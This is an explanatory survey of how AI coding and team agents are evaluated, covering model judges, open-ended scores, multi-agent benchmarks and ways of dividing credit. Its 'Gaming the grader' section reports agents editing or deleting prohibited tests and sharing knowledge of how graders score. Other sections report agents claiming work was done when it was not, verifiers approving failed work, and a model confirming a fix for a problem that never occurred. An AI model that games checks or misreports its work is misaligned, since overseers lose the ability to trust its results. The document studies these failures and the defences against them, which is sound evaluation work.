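Each model ran once on each of 46 tasks, so a 28% pass rate has a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points, and small gaps between models mean little. The evaluation also leaves out Anthropic's models and predates OpenAI's GPT-6. The effect of the grading threshold is more likely to last than the ranking of models, because strict grading will produce ties on any set of tasks that few models can finish.

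### Rubrics and model judges

Some qualities are hard to test with a program. A web page can contain every required button and still be unpleasant to use. For such work, the examiner can write a rubric, or list of criteria, and have a language model judge the result against it. A model judge can assess layout, clarity and the quality of an explanation thousands of times. It can also miss faults, and two judges may disagree about the same work.

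*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines rubrics with a simulated user. It has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios covering games, websites, other programming, research and the use of outside tools. Each scenario contains up to five tasks that get harder and build on one another. In one scenario, the agent creates the board game Gomoku and then adds features to it.

Twenty experts prepared the tasks, the rubrics and the scripts that apply them. Four more experts reviewed the whole set, and a task went back for revision unless all four approved it. Ordinary code checks the criteria where a correct answer exists, and a model reads the agent's code and files where the work needs judgment. For games and websites, a script also clicks through the product and records the screen, a second model judges the recorded images, and the final score is the average of the two models' scores.

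An agent passes a task if it scores at least 60%. If it scores less, for example by meeting only five of ten criteria, the simulated user tells it which criteria it failed and why, and the agent tries again. Simulating the user saves the cost of having a person respond to every attempt, and lets the researchers measure how well a model uses criticism.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both passed 28.1% of tasks within one round of feedback. Within two rounds, GPT-5.2 reached 53.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 37.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 9.4%. GPT-5.2 also had the highest average score, 56.5%. These results are from January 2026 and are a poor guide to current models, but they show that a ranking can depend on how many rounds of feedback models get.

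Li, Shi and colleagues validated the judges by having four experts score 50 tasks with the same rubrics. The agreement between people and models had a kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.93 means they agree 96.5% of the time. The researchers checked the simulated user separately. For 50 runs, four experts wrote their own explanations of the failed criteria, and four others rated how well the model's feedback matched those explanations. The average rating was 4.69 out of 5.

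That rating shows that the feedback was accurate, but not that a real customer would give it. Few customers can list every fault in a product and explain each one. An agent that receives such a list only has to fix the faults, whereas in ordinary work it would first have to find them. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) instead instructs its simulated user to act like a busy colleague who deals with one question at a time, leaves technical details to the agent and never hints at topics that have not come up yet. This is probably closer to real work, though it makes the score depend more on how the model plays the user.

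A judge can also agree well with human reviewers on average but less well on some subjects. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), another simulated office, the judge agreed with human reviewers 93.6% of the time on most answers but only 81.7% of the time on those about keeping confidences, where a mistaken pass could be harmful. When the judge erred in the reviewed runs, it was too lenient, so the reported pass rates may be too high. The judge and the agents are also both language models, so they may overlook the same things.

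Comparing a judge's grades with people's is most useful when researchers report the agreement for each kind of criterion and include plenty of work that is wrong in subtle ways. A judge could agree with people on nearly every obvious success and failure and still often misgrade the borderline cases that decide a ranking.

### Speed, profit and other open-ended scores

An open-ended score has no fixed maximum. An examiner might measure how fast a program runs, how much a simulated business earns, or how cheaply an agent completes a set of jobs. Such a score distinguishes a good solution from an excellent one, and the examiner doesn't have to know the best possible answer in advance. Benchmarks scored this way also take longer to saturate.

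An open-ended score can leave out something people care about. A program can run faster by skipping necessary calculations, and a business can raise this month's profit by neglecting its customers. Examiners therefore add conditions. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, one task requires the agent to speed up a database while keeping its answers correct, and another requires it to reduce computing costs without missing any deadlines. These conditions need their own tests, so an open-ended score still relies partly on hidden tests.

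The choice of formula can again reverse a ranking. Suppose two programs each take 100 seconds. Agent A cuts both to 50 seconds, making each twice as fast. Agent B leaves one unchanged and cuts the other to 20 seconds, making it five times as fast. B has the higher average speed-up, at 3 compared with A's 2, but A's programs take 100 seconds in total and B's take 120. If people run both programs equally often, A saves them more time.

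Luck can also affect scores, especially in a simulated market or a game. Repeating the task under different conditions shows whether a high score was a fluke. Researchers can also have skilled people do the same job with the same tools and time. Without such a comparison, a reader cannot tell whether doubling a program's speed was impressive or easy. METR similarly used human performance to decide which graded scores counted as success.

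### Gaming the grader

Gaming the grader, or reward hacking, means raising the score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. An agent might change the tests, or write a program that recognises the test cases and returns stored answers. Agents tried to game the grader in 13.8% of SWE-Marathon attempts. Cornelißen reports that agents altered or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 SWE-CoWork assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests. These changes broke the instructions, but they do not prove an intention to cheat, because programmers often have good reasons to update a test.

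Hidden checks are the most common defence. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench gives its repair agents a few simple public checks, but most of the points come from hidden cases with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values and rotated images. A program that only repeats the public answers will score poorly.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements, with a few example cases for practice. They then froze the finished agents and tested them on unseen cases that covered the full requirements. Systems that had scored above 90 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026). Of the 50 attempts to create an agent, 20 scored zero.

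Not all of this was gaming. Some of the systems failed to run, and others fitted the examples too closely. An agent can do this without meaning to cheat if it mistakes a few examples for the whole job. Hidden cases expose the poor result either way, but not its cause.

Agents also learn about hidden checks from their scores. A simulated user who lists the failed criteria reveals much of the rubric. This is fine for studying how agents respond to criticism, but it makes the final score weaker evidence that they can find faults themselves. METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents found that they had also shared with one another what they learned about how an evaluation was scored.

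Isolation is meant to keep an agent from reaching the answers, the grader or other agents' work. AgencyBench separates the area where the agent works from the area used for grading. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench runs the grader in the same environment as the agent, but only after the agent has finished. For several of its games, the grader replays the agent's recorded moves in a fresh copy instead of relying on the score on the screen. Cutting off the internet makes isolation stricter, but it also removes documentation and other help that a programmer would normally use.

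Examiners can also read the transcripts, which record an agent's actions and their results. A transcript may show that a high score came from a stored answer, or that a suspicious change had an innocent explanation. But a long run can produce millions of tokens, so people can't read every transcript. Usually a model searches the transcripts first and people examine the cases it flags. People should also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how much the model missed.

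Once examiners detect an exploit, they have to decide how it should affect the score. ORGWorld gives the whole workday a zero if the agent takes a prohibited action. That makes sense if one such action would be unacceptable at work, but the zero doesn't distinguish an agent that broke the rules from one that followed them and failed the task. Reporting the number of violations alongside the score makes the difference visible, much as Wang and colleagues score a team's conduct separately from its patch.

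## How is a task built so that it takes a team?

Several agents given the same task may not work on it together. Suppose a planner, a programmer and a reviewer all receive the Django user-name report, and each can read everything and change the code. The programmer can ignore the plan, fix the pattern and run the tests, and the reviewer can approve the result without opening it. The team passes, but the programmer would have passed alone. *OpenCollab* (2026), which describes software for running teams of coding agents, found that a team's planned handoffs may never happen, and concluded that the difference between a team's pass rate and a single agent's cannot be treated as the effect of teamwork.

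### Keeping one agent from doing everything

The examiner can split the information so that each agent holds something the others need. This works only if no agent can work out the missing part for itself. Withholding Grosse's report would make little difference, because a good agent might spot the faulty pattern by reading the program. To check the split, the examiner can give one agent only its own share of the information and see how often it succeeds.

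A task can also split permissions, so that one agent edits the program and another approves the change, as in the SWE-Team-Bench tasks of Wang and colleagues. Restricting each agent's file access enforces this split more reliably than written instructions, which an agent can disregard.

Overlapping edits create a different kind of dependence. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of one agent renaming a field while another writes code that uses the old name. Each agent's copy of the program works, but combining the copies produces a fault. A single agent could easily do both jobs, so the examiner has to assign them to different agents. Such a test measures the problems caused by dividing the work, but doesn't show whether the work needed a team.

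Finally, the job can be too large for one agent in the time allowed. The 40-hour project described earlier takes four people 22 hours, so a 24-hour deadline would rule out one person but not the team. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) introduces MSEval, which has tasks on this scale. A team starts from written requirements, divides the work, and deploys a complete web system. Deadlines become outdated as agents get faster. An agent that worked twice as fast would finish the 40-hour project in 20 hours, without a team. A team also uses more computing than one agent in the same time, so the two need to be compared at equal budget.

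### CooperBench: two features in one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses overlapping edits to build 652 tasks from 12 code libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. The researchers prepared 199 features to add to these libraries, and each task pairs two features for the same version of a library, so ten features for one version give 45 tasks. This produces many tasks from relatively few features, but because many tasks share a feature, the 652 results provide less information than results from 652 unrelated tasks would.

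The features are small. On average, the human solution changes 52 lines in one or two files, and a model that estimates difficulty put half of the features at 15 minutes to an hour of work. If two agents fail at a task this small, the programming is less likely to be the reason.

One task involves Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages. Its `groupby` filter can group a list of users by city. One agent has to add an option called `case_sensitive`, which makes the filter treat "CA" and "ca" as different values and is off by default. The other agent has to add an option called `reverse`, which puts the groups in descending order. Both options go in the list of inputs at the top of the function, so the agents have to change the same few lines.

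Each agent works on its own copy of the program and cannot see the other's, but they can send each other messages at any time. In one attempt they exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. They agreed that the function occupied lines 1161 to 1230 and decided who would edit what. To avoid a clash, the second agent put both options into its own copy. It then wrongly reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default, and the first agent did not correct it.

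When both agents finish, the examiner merges their changes. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of a program, can combine edits to different places automatically but reports a conflict when two edits change the same place. If an ordinary merge does not produce a program that passes, the examiner tries keeping both sides' lines. If that fails, a small language model trained for the purpose cleans up the conflicting lines. The examiner then runs the tests for both features on the merged program. The Jinja pair failed, but one message stating the correct default and asking the other agent to copy it exactly would have prevented this.

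In the single-agent baseline, one agent adds both features. The table gives the share of the 652 tasks that each model solved with one agent and with two. The coordination gap is the difference between the two shares, and the last column shows how much of the single agent's success rate remained when two agents divided the work.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Coordination gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
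| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 20.2 points | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 21.3 points | 55% |
| MiniMax M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 22.2 points | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 21.6% | 13.3% | 8.3 points | 62% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | 1.7 points | 73% |

The gap in points makes weak models' losses look small. Qwen3-Instruct's gap, for example, is tiny because it solved only 41 tasks to begin with. The share of its score that a model keeps is a fairer measure, but it is unreliable with so few tasks. MiniMax M2 lost the most by either measure, even though it was much better at coding than the two Qwen models. Across all five models, the gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

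Part of any gap could come from agents that fail at their own half of the job. Khatua and colleagues therefore looked separately at pairs in which each agent could add its own feature when working alone. The best models still failed about half the time in these pairs, which is the strongest evidence in the study that dividing the work caused failures.

### What the messages achieved

Switching off messaging made almost no difference to how many tasks the agents solved. GPT-5 solved 27.9% either way, and the average across the five models was 17.6% without messaging and 17.1% with it. When agents could send messages, they spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication.

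Messages did reduce merge conflicts. With an ordinary merge alone, GPT-5's success rate was 13.9% without messages and 20.4% with them. The advantage disappeared once the examiner tried the other ways of merging, which repaired many of the same conflicts. So the finding that messages don't help depends partly on a generous scoring procedure, and GPT-5's messages would have helped on a project with no automatic repair.

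Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs when an agent's opening message contained a plan, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The difference appeared in seven of the eight difficulty groups. Agents also mentioned exact line numbers and file names more often in runs without conflicts. Agents that asked many questions had more conflicts, probably because they were already having problems.

Agreeing on line numbers settled where each Jinja agent would work and prevented a conflict that Git would have reported. The agents also needed to agree on what the code does, but they never discussed it, so they missed a problem that only the tests could reveal.

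To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read the records of 50 failed attempts and sorted the causes into three groups:

- **Expectation (42%).** An agent knew what its partner was doing but worked as though it didn't. In one case an agent announced that it would call a function its partner was writing, heard exactly where the partner would put it, and then wrote code as if the function would not exist.
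- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the merged program did not contain it. The partner had no way to verify the report.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange what they needed. One asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer, so both carried on with different assumptions.

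The categories overlap. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), in which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes the study, quotes an agent that warned its partner not to add a certain section of code because this would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the whole section, including the first agent's part. The partner's version of that part was wrong and ended up in the merged program. The warning was clear and the partner had evidently read it, so better wording would not have helped.

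Khatua and colleagues group the failures differently in the version of the paper presented at the COLM conference in October 2026. They combine broken commitments with wrong expectations and add problems with version control, the tools that let programmers share and merge their work. The original percentages are based on 50 attempts, so the exact shares matter less than the examples.

### Newer models and human pairs

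The five models date from 2025, and later results are better in absolute terms. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks, more than a quarter, as broken. Tasks that nobody can pass lower the scores of pairs and single agents by the same proportion, so they shrink the gap in points but don't change the share of the single-agent score that pairs keep.

Du and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks in three arrangements. A single agent solved 26, two agents in CooperBench's original arrangement solved 13, and two agents using Relic, the researchers' own system, solved 28. The coordination gap was therefore still large in a 2026 model, but it depended on how the pair was organised. The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to show that two agents did better than one.

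Relic lets agents propose rules after something goes wrong, such as requiring another agent to review any change to shared code before it is merged. Once the team approves a rule, the software enforces it, which could help with the problem of agents breaking their commitments. In a separate experiment with new agents on new projects, 25.4% of required behaviours worked when the agents inherited no rules, 34.6% when they inherited the rules as text, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them.

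Relic solved 79.1% of the 469 tasks that Du and colleagues kept. They report 74.4% for an earlier arrangement in which a lead agent works with one other member, and 59.1% for two equal agents with a shared repository. According to CooperBench's documentation, the two equal agents can publish their changes, fetch their partner's and resolve conflicts themselves before their work reaches the examiner. Only the comparison on 47 tasks held the model constant, so the differences between these three figures may partly reflect better models.

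Having a lead takes time. CooperBench (2026) reported in May that, on the full set of tasks, the member typically finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the lead then needed about as long again to combine the work. Two equal agents finished at about 2 minutes 39 seconds and 3 minutes 26 seconds, and neither waited for the other. Leads spent part of their time chasing the member to mark items as done on a shared task list. Removing the formal rules about updating that list barely changed the lead's accuracy.

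In the original study, success on 46 tasks fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, some of that decline was inevitable, because more features had to work. But if each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent score, success would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so the extra features would not explain the whole decline. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents that plan physical tasks together, found a smaller decline, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 held fairly steady, while weaker models had the sharper drops.

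Recent agents can also coordinate well in games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), they scored up to 21.93 out of 25 at two-player Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The best earlier result for language models was 17.5. Programs trained specially for such games still scored higher when playing with copies of themselves. Games have fixed rules and few legal moves, so this is weak evidence about merging code, but it suggests that the failures of 2025 were not a permanent limit.

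Khatua and colleagues gave the tasks to pairs of human developers under the same restrictions. The human pairs solved nine out of ten, while the agent pairs solved three out of ten, so the restrictions alone do not make the tasks impractical. But this comparison does not show that two people did better than one person would have done alone.

### TeamBench: roles that the operating system enforces

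*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits both information and permissions among three roles. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor writes the code, and a verifier decides whether to approve it. Many systems assign such roles only in the prompt, so nothing prevents one agent from doing another's job. TeamBench runs each role in a separate container, a sealed-off part of the computer, and the operating system controls what each role can access.

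| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirements | Reads | No access | Reads |
| Program files | No access | Reads and edits | Reads |
| Commands | Cannot run | Runs | Cannot run |
| Final verdict | No access | No access | Writes |

The executor receives only a short brief. If the Django repair took this form, the brief might state that strange user names were getting through, and the full requirements would add that accented letters must stay legal. Unless the planner passed on that requirement, the executor could write the crude repair that rejects "René". The task would not measure teamwork if the program's existing tests covered "René", because the executor could find the requirement there.

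For this reason Kim and colleagues wrote 161 of their 851 task templates themselves and put the critical requirements only in the full specification. Another 650 templates come from real bug reports. Keeping information apart is harder in these, because a capable agent can usually start from the bug report and learn much of the rest from the program. The remaining templates cover data analysis and responses to system failures. A generator fills in the details of each template, such as names and the location of a fault, so the researchers can produce versions that no model has seen.

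They measure how much the split matters by running two single agents for comparison. One has full access, and the other has the executor's tools and brief but not the requirements. The teamwork necessity index then shows how much of the difference the team recovers:

index = (team score − restricted score) / (full-access score − restricted score)

Suppose the agent with full access scores 0.8, the restricted agent 0.4 and the team 0.7. The index is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75, so the team recovered three quarters of the score that the restricted agent lost by not having the requirements. Kim and colleagues summarise the index only over tasks where the two single agents differ by more than 0.05. When the difference is smaller, the requirements hardly affected the score, so the task is a poor test of whether the planner communicated them.

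#### Equal pass rates, different behaviour

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues compared enforced roles with roles given only in the prompt. They planned 450 runs on 25 tasks, with models from three companies, and 400 of the runs were valid. The pass rates did not differ significantly, but 25 tasks could be too few to detect a modest difference.

The verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when roles were given only by prompt, and 72 times when roles were enforced. Executors did more of their own planning when roles were enforced (416 instances compared with 261), perhaps because they lacked information they could otherwise have looked up.

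A pass rate measures the finished program, so it doesn't show who did the work or whether anyone checked it. If a verifier rewrites the code and then approves it, the program may well pass, but it hasn't had the independent check the verifier was added to provide. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting the pass rate together with how often agents step outside their roles.

The verifiers were also poor judges. Of the submissions that failed the automatic tests and received a verdict, they approved 49.4%. The rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Verifiers rejected good work at most 19% of the time in any combination of models. Some approved without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the work was done. Many verifiers gave no verdict. If these cases count as refusals to approve, the false approval rate falls to 22.3%.

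Information also got lost between the requirements and their execution. The planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executors' commands and their results. The true loss is probably smaller, since an executor can follow a requirement without repeating its wording.

#### When the team helped

Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 13 models tested, passed 37.8% of tasks as a team and 35.6% alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher as a team than alone, while GPT-5.4 Mini scored 4.4 points lower. In a more detailed experiment on 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the team's average partial score was only half a point higher than the single agent's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

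That average combines very different results across tasks. On the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, the team scored 15.7 points higher. On the three fifths where the single agent scored highest, the team scored 7 to 10 points lower. Kim and colleagues conclude that planning helps an agent that is stuck, whereas a verifier can spoil work that was nearly finished. Chance may explain some of this pattern. If the single agent was unlucky on a task, that task can land in the lowest group, where the team will tend to look better even if it adds nothing. The reverse happens at the top.

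Removing the verifier in this experiment raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed TeamBench's published runs with six models on a smaller set of 28 tasks, and found that removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. The two results come from different tasks, models and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they leave the verifier's value unsettled.

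*Global Coherence* also shows how a grading rule can create an apparent benefit from teamwork. Under TeamBench's default rule, the team passed 35.4% of the time and a fully informed single agent 15.9%. Most of that difference arose because single agents often did not write the file in which the verifier signs off the work. TeamBench's own leaderboard does not fail a run for lacking this file. When the same runs were graded that way, the team passed 36.0% of the time and the single agent 31.1%, and the difference was no longer significant.

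#### People in the same roles

Eighteen people also took part, in 40 sessions. Those working alone typically needed 11 minutes, and teams of three needed 26. When one person worked with two agents, the session typically lasted 3 minutes and involved two actions, and the verifier passed the work in 16 of 17 such sessions. People working with agents seem to have mostly approved what the agents produced.

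In 17 of 32 survey responses after the team sessions, participants blamed difficulties on time pressure, and in 14 they blamed information that had not reached the right person. Only four responses mentioned missed verification, but people who overlook a fault usually don't know it, so the low count is limited evidence of good checking. The sample is also too small for a firm comparison with the agents.

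### The Collaboration Gap: two halves of a map

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze task that involves no programming. The maze is a six-by-six grid with walls on about 30% of the squares and a route of seven to nine steps. Two agents each receive a copy of the map with about half the squares hidden, but together the copies show every square. The agents talk, agree on each move before making it, and have up to 50 turns to reach the goal.

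The researchers gave the agents no format for their conversation, so another model reads it afterwards and extracts the agreed route, which a program checks against the full map. The score is the share of the distance covered:

score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the remaining distance to the goal from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. A pair that ends up further from the goal than it started scores below zero.

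Each of the 32 models also solved mazes alone, once with the complete map and once with the two half-maps. The difference between the two solo results shows how hard it is to combine the halves. Any further drop when two agents each hold one half comes from having to cooperate. About half of the models scored almost perfectly with the complete map, and around a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. Nearly all of the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than they had alone.

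The size of the drop varied widely between models. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 and two copies of xAI's Grok 3 mini scored 0.90, but two copies of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39, although that model could solve the mazes by itself. Small models trained to imitate larger ones had the largest drops.

In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row then column, and the second read them as column then row. Neither noticed the confusion because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. The second agent mistook a description of one square for a description of another and rejected the proposed move.

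#### Pairing different models

When a strong model worked with a weak one, the score usually fell between the scores each got when paired with a copy of itself. The score also depended on which model spoke first. The pair of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In its opening message, o3 set out a coordinate system, listed every square it could see and asked about particular squares it couldn't. GPT-4.1 mini opened by explaining a few symbols and suggesting a move to the right. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, o3 partly copied its loose style and planned only a step or two ahead.

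A weak partner could lower a model's score below what it got with a copy of itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.36 and 0.39 with their own copies, but 0.28 or 0.32 with each other, depending on which model started. These differences are close to the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception in the other direction, scoring 0.48 with its own copy but 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini started the conversation. That was also higher than the 0.76 Gemini 2.5 Flash scored with a copy of itself.

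Davidson and colleagues then had a strong model take the first turn or turns and a weak one replace it for the rest. A single opening message from o3 greatly improved the scores of the two weak models they tested. o3 had seen only its own half of the map when it wrote that message, so it could not simply have supplied the route. Bringing o3 in later to help two weak models was less effective the longer they had been talking. Early messages seem to establish conventions that are hard to change afterwards, which fits CooperBench's finding that pairs with an opening plan had fewer conflicts.

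The models date from 2025, and a maze is very different from a software project. But the study separates the difficulty of the task from the difficulty of sharing it more cleanly than a programming benchmark can. The separation is imperfect because agents working alone could review their answer before submitting it, while pairs had to agree on one move at a time. Davidson and colleagues suggest that coding agents face a similar problem when a program is too large for one context window, because each agent then sees only some of the files.

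### SlackBench: reading a team's records

*SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) scatters information across a project's records but gives all of it to one agent, so it tests whether that agent can understand a team's work, not whether several agents can work as a team. It has 140 questions about 15 channels in Slack, a workplace chat service, with about 3,000 messages linked to 14 code repositories and 9 Google Docs.

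People led small research projects in Slack, with AI agents as assistants, to create the records without publishing anyone's private messages. People wrote about 35% of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35%. The code and results that the messages discuss are real.

Some questions ask for a fact that the agent can find only by combining a conversation with the code. Others rest on a false assumption or have no answer in the records, and the agent has to recognise this and explain why. The agent may also have to summarise a person's contributions for a recommendation letter, or identify a member who has been avoiding work. To create such a member, the researchers altered the whole history, giving the person vague messages and reassigning their results to others, so that no single message reveals the answer.

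Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at about 80%, and most of the 33 combinations of model and scaffold scored below 66%. Some models were much worse at handling false assumptions than at searching. When GPT-6.1 Sol was asked about the fix for a problem that had never occurred, it first confirmed that the fix had worked, and noted only at the end that its answer concerned a different problem. An agent on a real team could mislead its colleagues this way, particularly if they read only the first line.

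## How is a team scored, and how is credit divided?

A team's score can measure its product (for example, whether a patch passes hidden tests) or its process (for example, whether the right agent reviewed the patch before release). A good product does not show that the process was sound. *MASIF* (2026) examined 1,828 runs of multi-agent systems and found mistakes in successful runs as well as failed ones. A team can also follow every step of a procedure and still deliver a faulty program.

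Someone who needs one working program may care only about the product, but someone who plans to use the same team for a year would also want to know whether its reviewer approves everything, because such a reviewer will eventually let a bad patch through.

### Three separate scores

Wang and colleagues' SWE-Team-Bench turns SWE-bench issues into team tasks and scores product and process separately. Each of its 250 scenarios has an implementer who edits the program, a reviewer, a code owner who approves changes to particular files, and a test owner who records the tests and submits the patch. In 150 of them, a fifth agent responsible for quality, security or releases must also sign off. The agents' private evidence averages 18 files per scenario.

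Every run passes or fails each of three measures. Task success means the patch passes the original SWE-bench tests. Workflow success means the right agents carried out all 11 or 12 required actions, such as reading their own records and approving the patch, and the approvals and test records are in order. Constraint success means the team respected limits set by individual owners, such as which files must change and which must not. Each measure is scored independently, so a patch that passes the tests counts as a task success even if nobody approved it.

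One scenario comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy can combine simple mathematical models into larger ones, and its `separability_matrix` function reports which inputs affect which outputs. When one combined model sits inside another, the function wrongly fills part of the matrix with ones, which mean that every input there affects every output. The implementer's private notes explain how to reproduce the fault and name `separable.py` as the only file to change. The reviewer's checklist requires the change to stay within that file, and the code owner's policy covers only that file. The test owner lists two tests for the repair and five for existing behaviour.

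The implementer is supposed to read its notes, write the patch and request a review. The reviewer approves the patch, the code owner grants an approval that names `separable.py`, and the test owner records both sets of tests and submits. If the agents do all this but the patch is wrong, the team passes on workflow and constraints but fails on the task. If the test owner submits a correct patch without the reviewer's approval, the team passes on the task but fails on workflow. A team would fail on constraints if the implementer edited a decoy file of secrets, which no team did in any scenario.

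The table shows results for three recent models, with every agent in a team running the same model. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show how often the patch was correct when the team completed the workflow and when it did not.

| Model | Correct patch | Completed workflow | Respected constraints | Correct if workflow complete | Correct if incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
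| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.2% | 78.4% | 98.8% | 36.7% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.8% | 47.2% | 90.8% | 27.1% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.6% | 53.2% | 86.4% | 18.8% | 7.7% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's teams completed 196 workflows, but only 72 of these produced a correct patch. Another 16 correct patches came from teams that did not complete the workflow. Completing the workflow was therefore associated with only modestly better patches.

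Part of the reason is that when the test owner runs the tests, the benchmark only records that it did so, without running the project's test suite. A real test owner would see a failure and send the patch back. The results are good evidence that completing a checklist does not make a patch correct, but they do not show that review and testing are useless.

The constraint scores are high partly because the benchmark's software completes some steps automatically, such as attaching the required files to the code owner's approval. The scores also leave out constraints that need judgment, such as whether a change slows the program down.

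#### Faults in the benchmark

The patch scores are probably too low. The benchmark added a two-line comment to the top of each source file it gave the agents. If a patch includes either of those lines, it cannot be applied to the real program, which lacks the comment, so it fails before the tests run. This happened to 47 of GPT-6.1 Sol's patches, 112 of Opus 5.5's and 66 of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Without these runs, the success rates would be about 43%, 38% and 18%. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 would shrink from 14 points to about 6, so the published scores are a poor guide to which model writes better patches.

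The workflow scores have a different problem: they can penalize a team when an agent refuses to approve what it cannot check, which is arguably that agent's job. In the 150 scenarios with a fifth agent, that agent could not read its own database tables and had to rely on its notes. Opus 5.5's fifth agent withheld its sign-off in 120 of them, and in 114 of those the team waited until it ran out of turns. GPT-6.1 Sol's fifth agent withheld its sign-off in 52, but in 49 of those the test owner submitted the patch anyway. Both outcomes count as workflow failures. In the 50 ordinary code reviews, which have no fifth agent, Opus 5.5 completed 96% of the workflows and GPT-6.1 Sol completed all of them.

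In an earlier set of runs, Wang and colleagues tested three other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which completed 84.8% of workflows. The missing tables affected only the later runs, so Opus 5.5's lower overall completion rate doesn't show that it is worse at following a procedure. On changes that span several files, which also have no fifth agent, Opus 5.5 completed 84% of workflows and Opus 4.7 completed 38%. In the earlier runs, Wang and colleagues also tested Opus 4.7's patches on only 50 scenarios and didn't test the other two models' patches.

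Each model ran only once per scenario, so the results don't show whether a team would fail the same scenario again. A score of 35.2% on 250 scenarios has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

#### When the agents' interests differ

All the agents in SWE-Team-Bench share the goal of fixing the issue. A single team score makes less sense when agents act for people with different interests, since a price that suits a buyer may be bad for the seller. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents had separate files and acted for different people or organisations. They scored the final result and, separately, how well each agent had served the person or organisation it represented. An agent can file a correct document and still leak confidential information while preparing it.

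In one legal task, an agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, but it had never contacted another agent that had a copy. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked another's factual claim against its source, so one agent's false statement could end up in the team's result unless the system itself checked it.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose an implementer working alone fixes 30% of issues, a reviewer working alone fixes none, and the two together fix 50%. The simplest way to measure each agent's contribution is to remove it and see how far the score drops. Without the reviewer, the score falls from 50% to 30%, so the reviewer gets 20 points. Without the implementer, it falls to zero, so the implementer gets 50. The credits add up to 70 points, more than the team scored, because the 20 points that require both agents count twice.

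The Shapley value avoids this double counting. To calculate it, the examiner imagines the members joining one at a time, notes how much each adds when it joins, and averages each member's additions over every possible joining order. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the method to Shapley's 1953 work.

| | Implementer | Reviewer | Total |
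|---|---|---|---|
| Added if the implementer joins first | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Added if the reviewer joins first | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Shapley value (average) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Removal | 50 | 20 | 70 |

For a team of n members, the formula is:

credit of member i = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is a group of the other members, s is its size, and v is the score a group achieves. The sum covers every possible S, including the empty group. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. In a team of two, both fractions are one half, which gives the averages in the table.

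*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes three properties that make a division of credit fair. The credits add up to the team's score, interchangeable members get equal credit, and a member that never changes the score gets none. If credits from separate tasks must also add up, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

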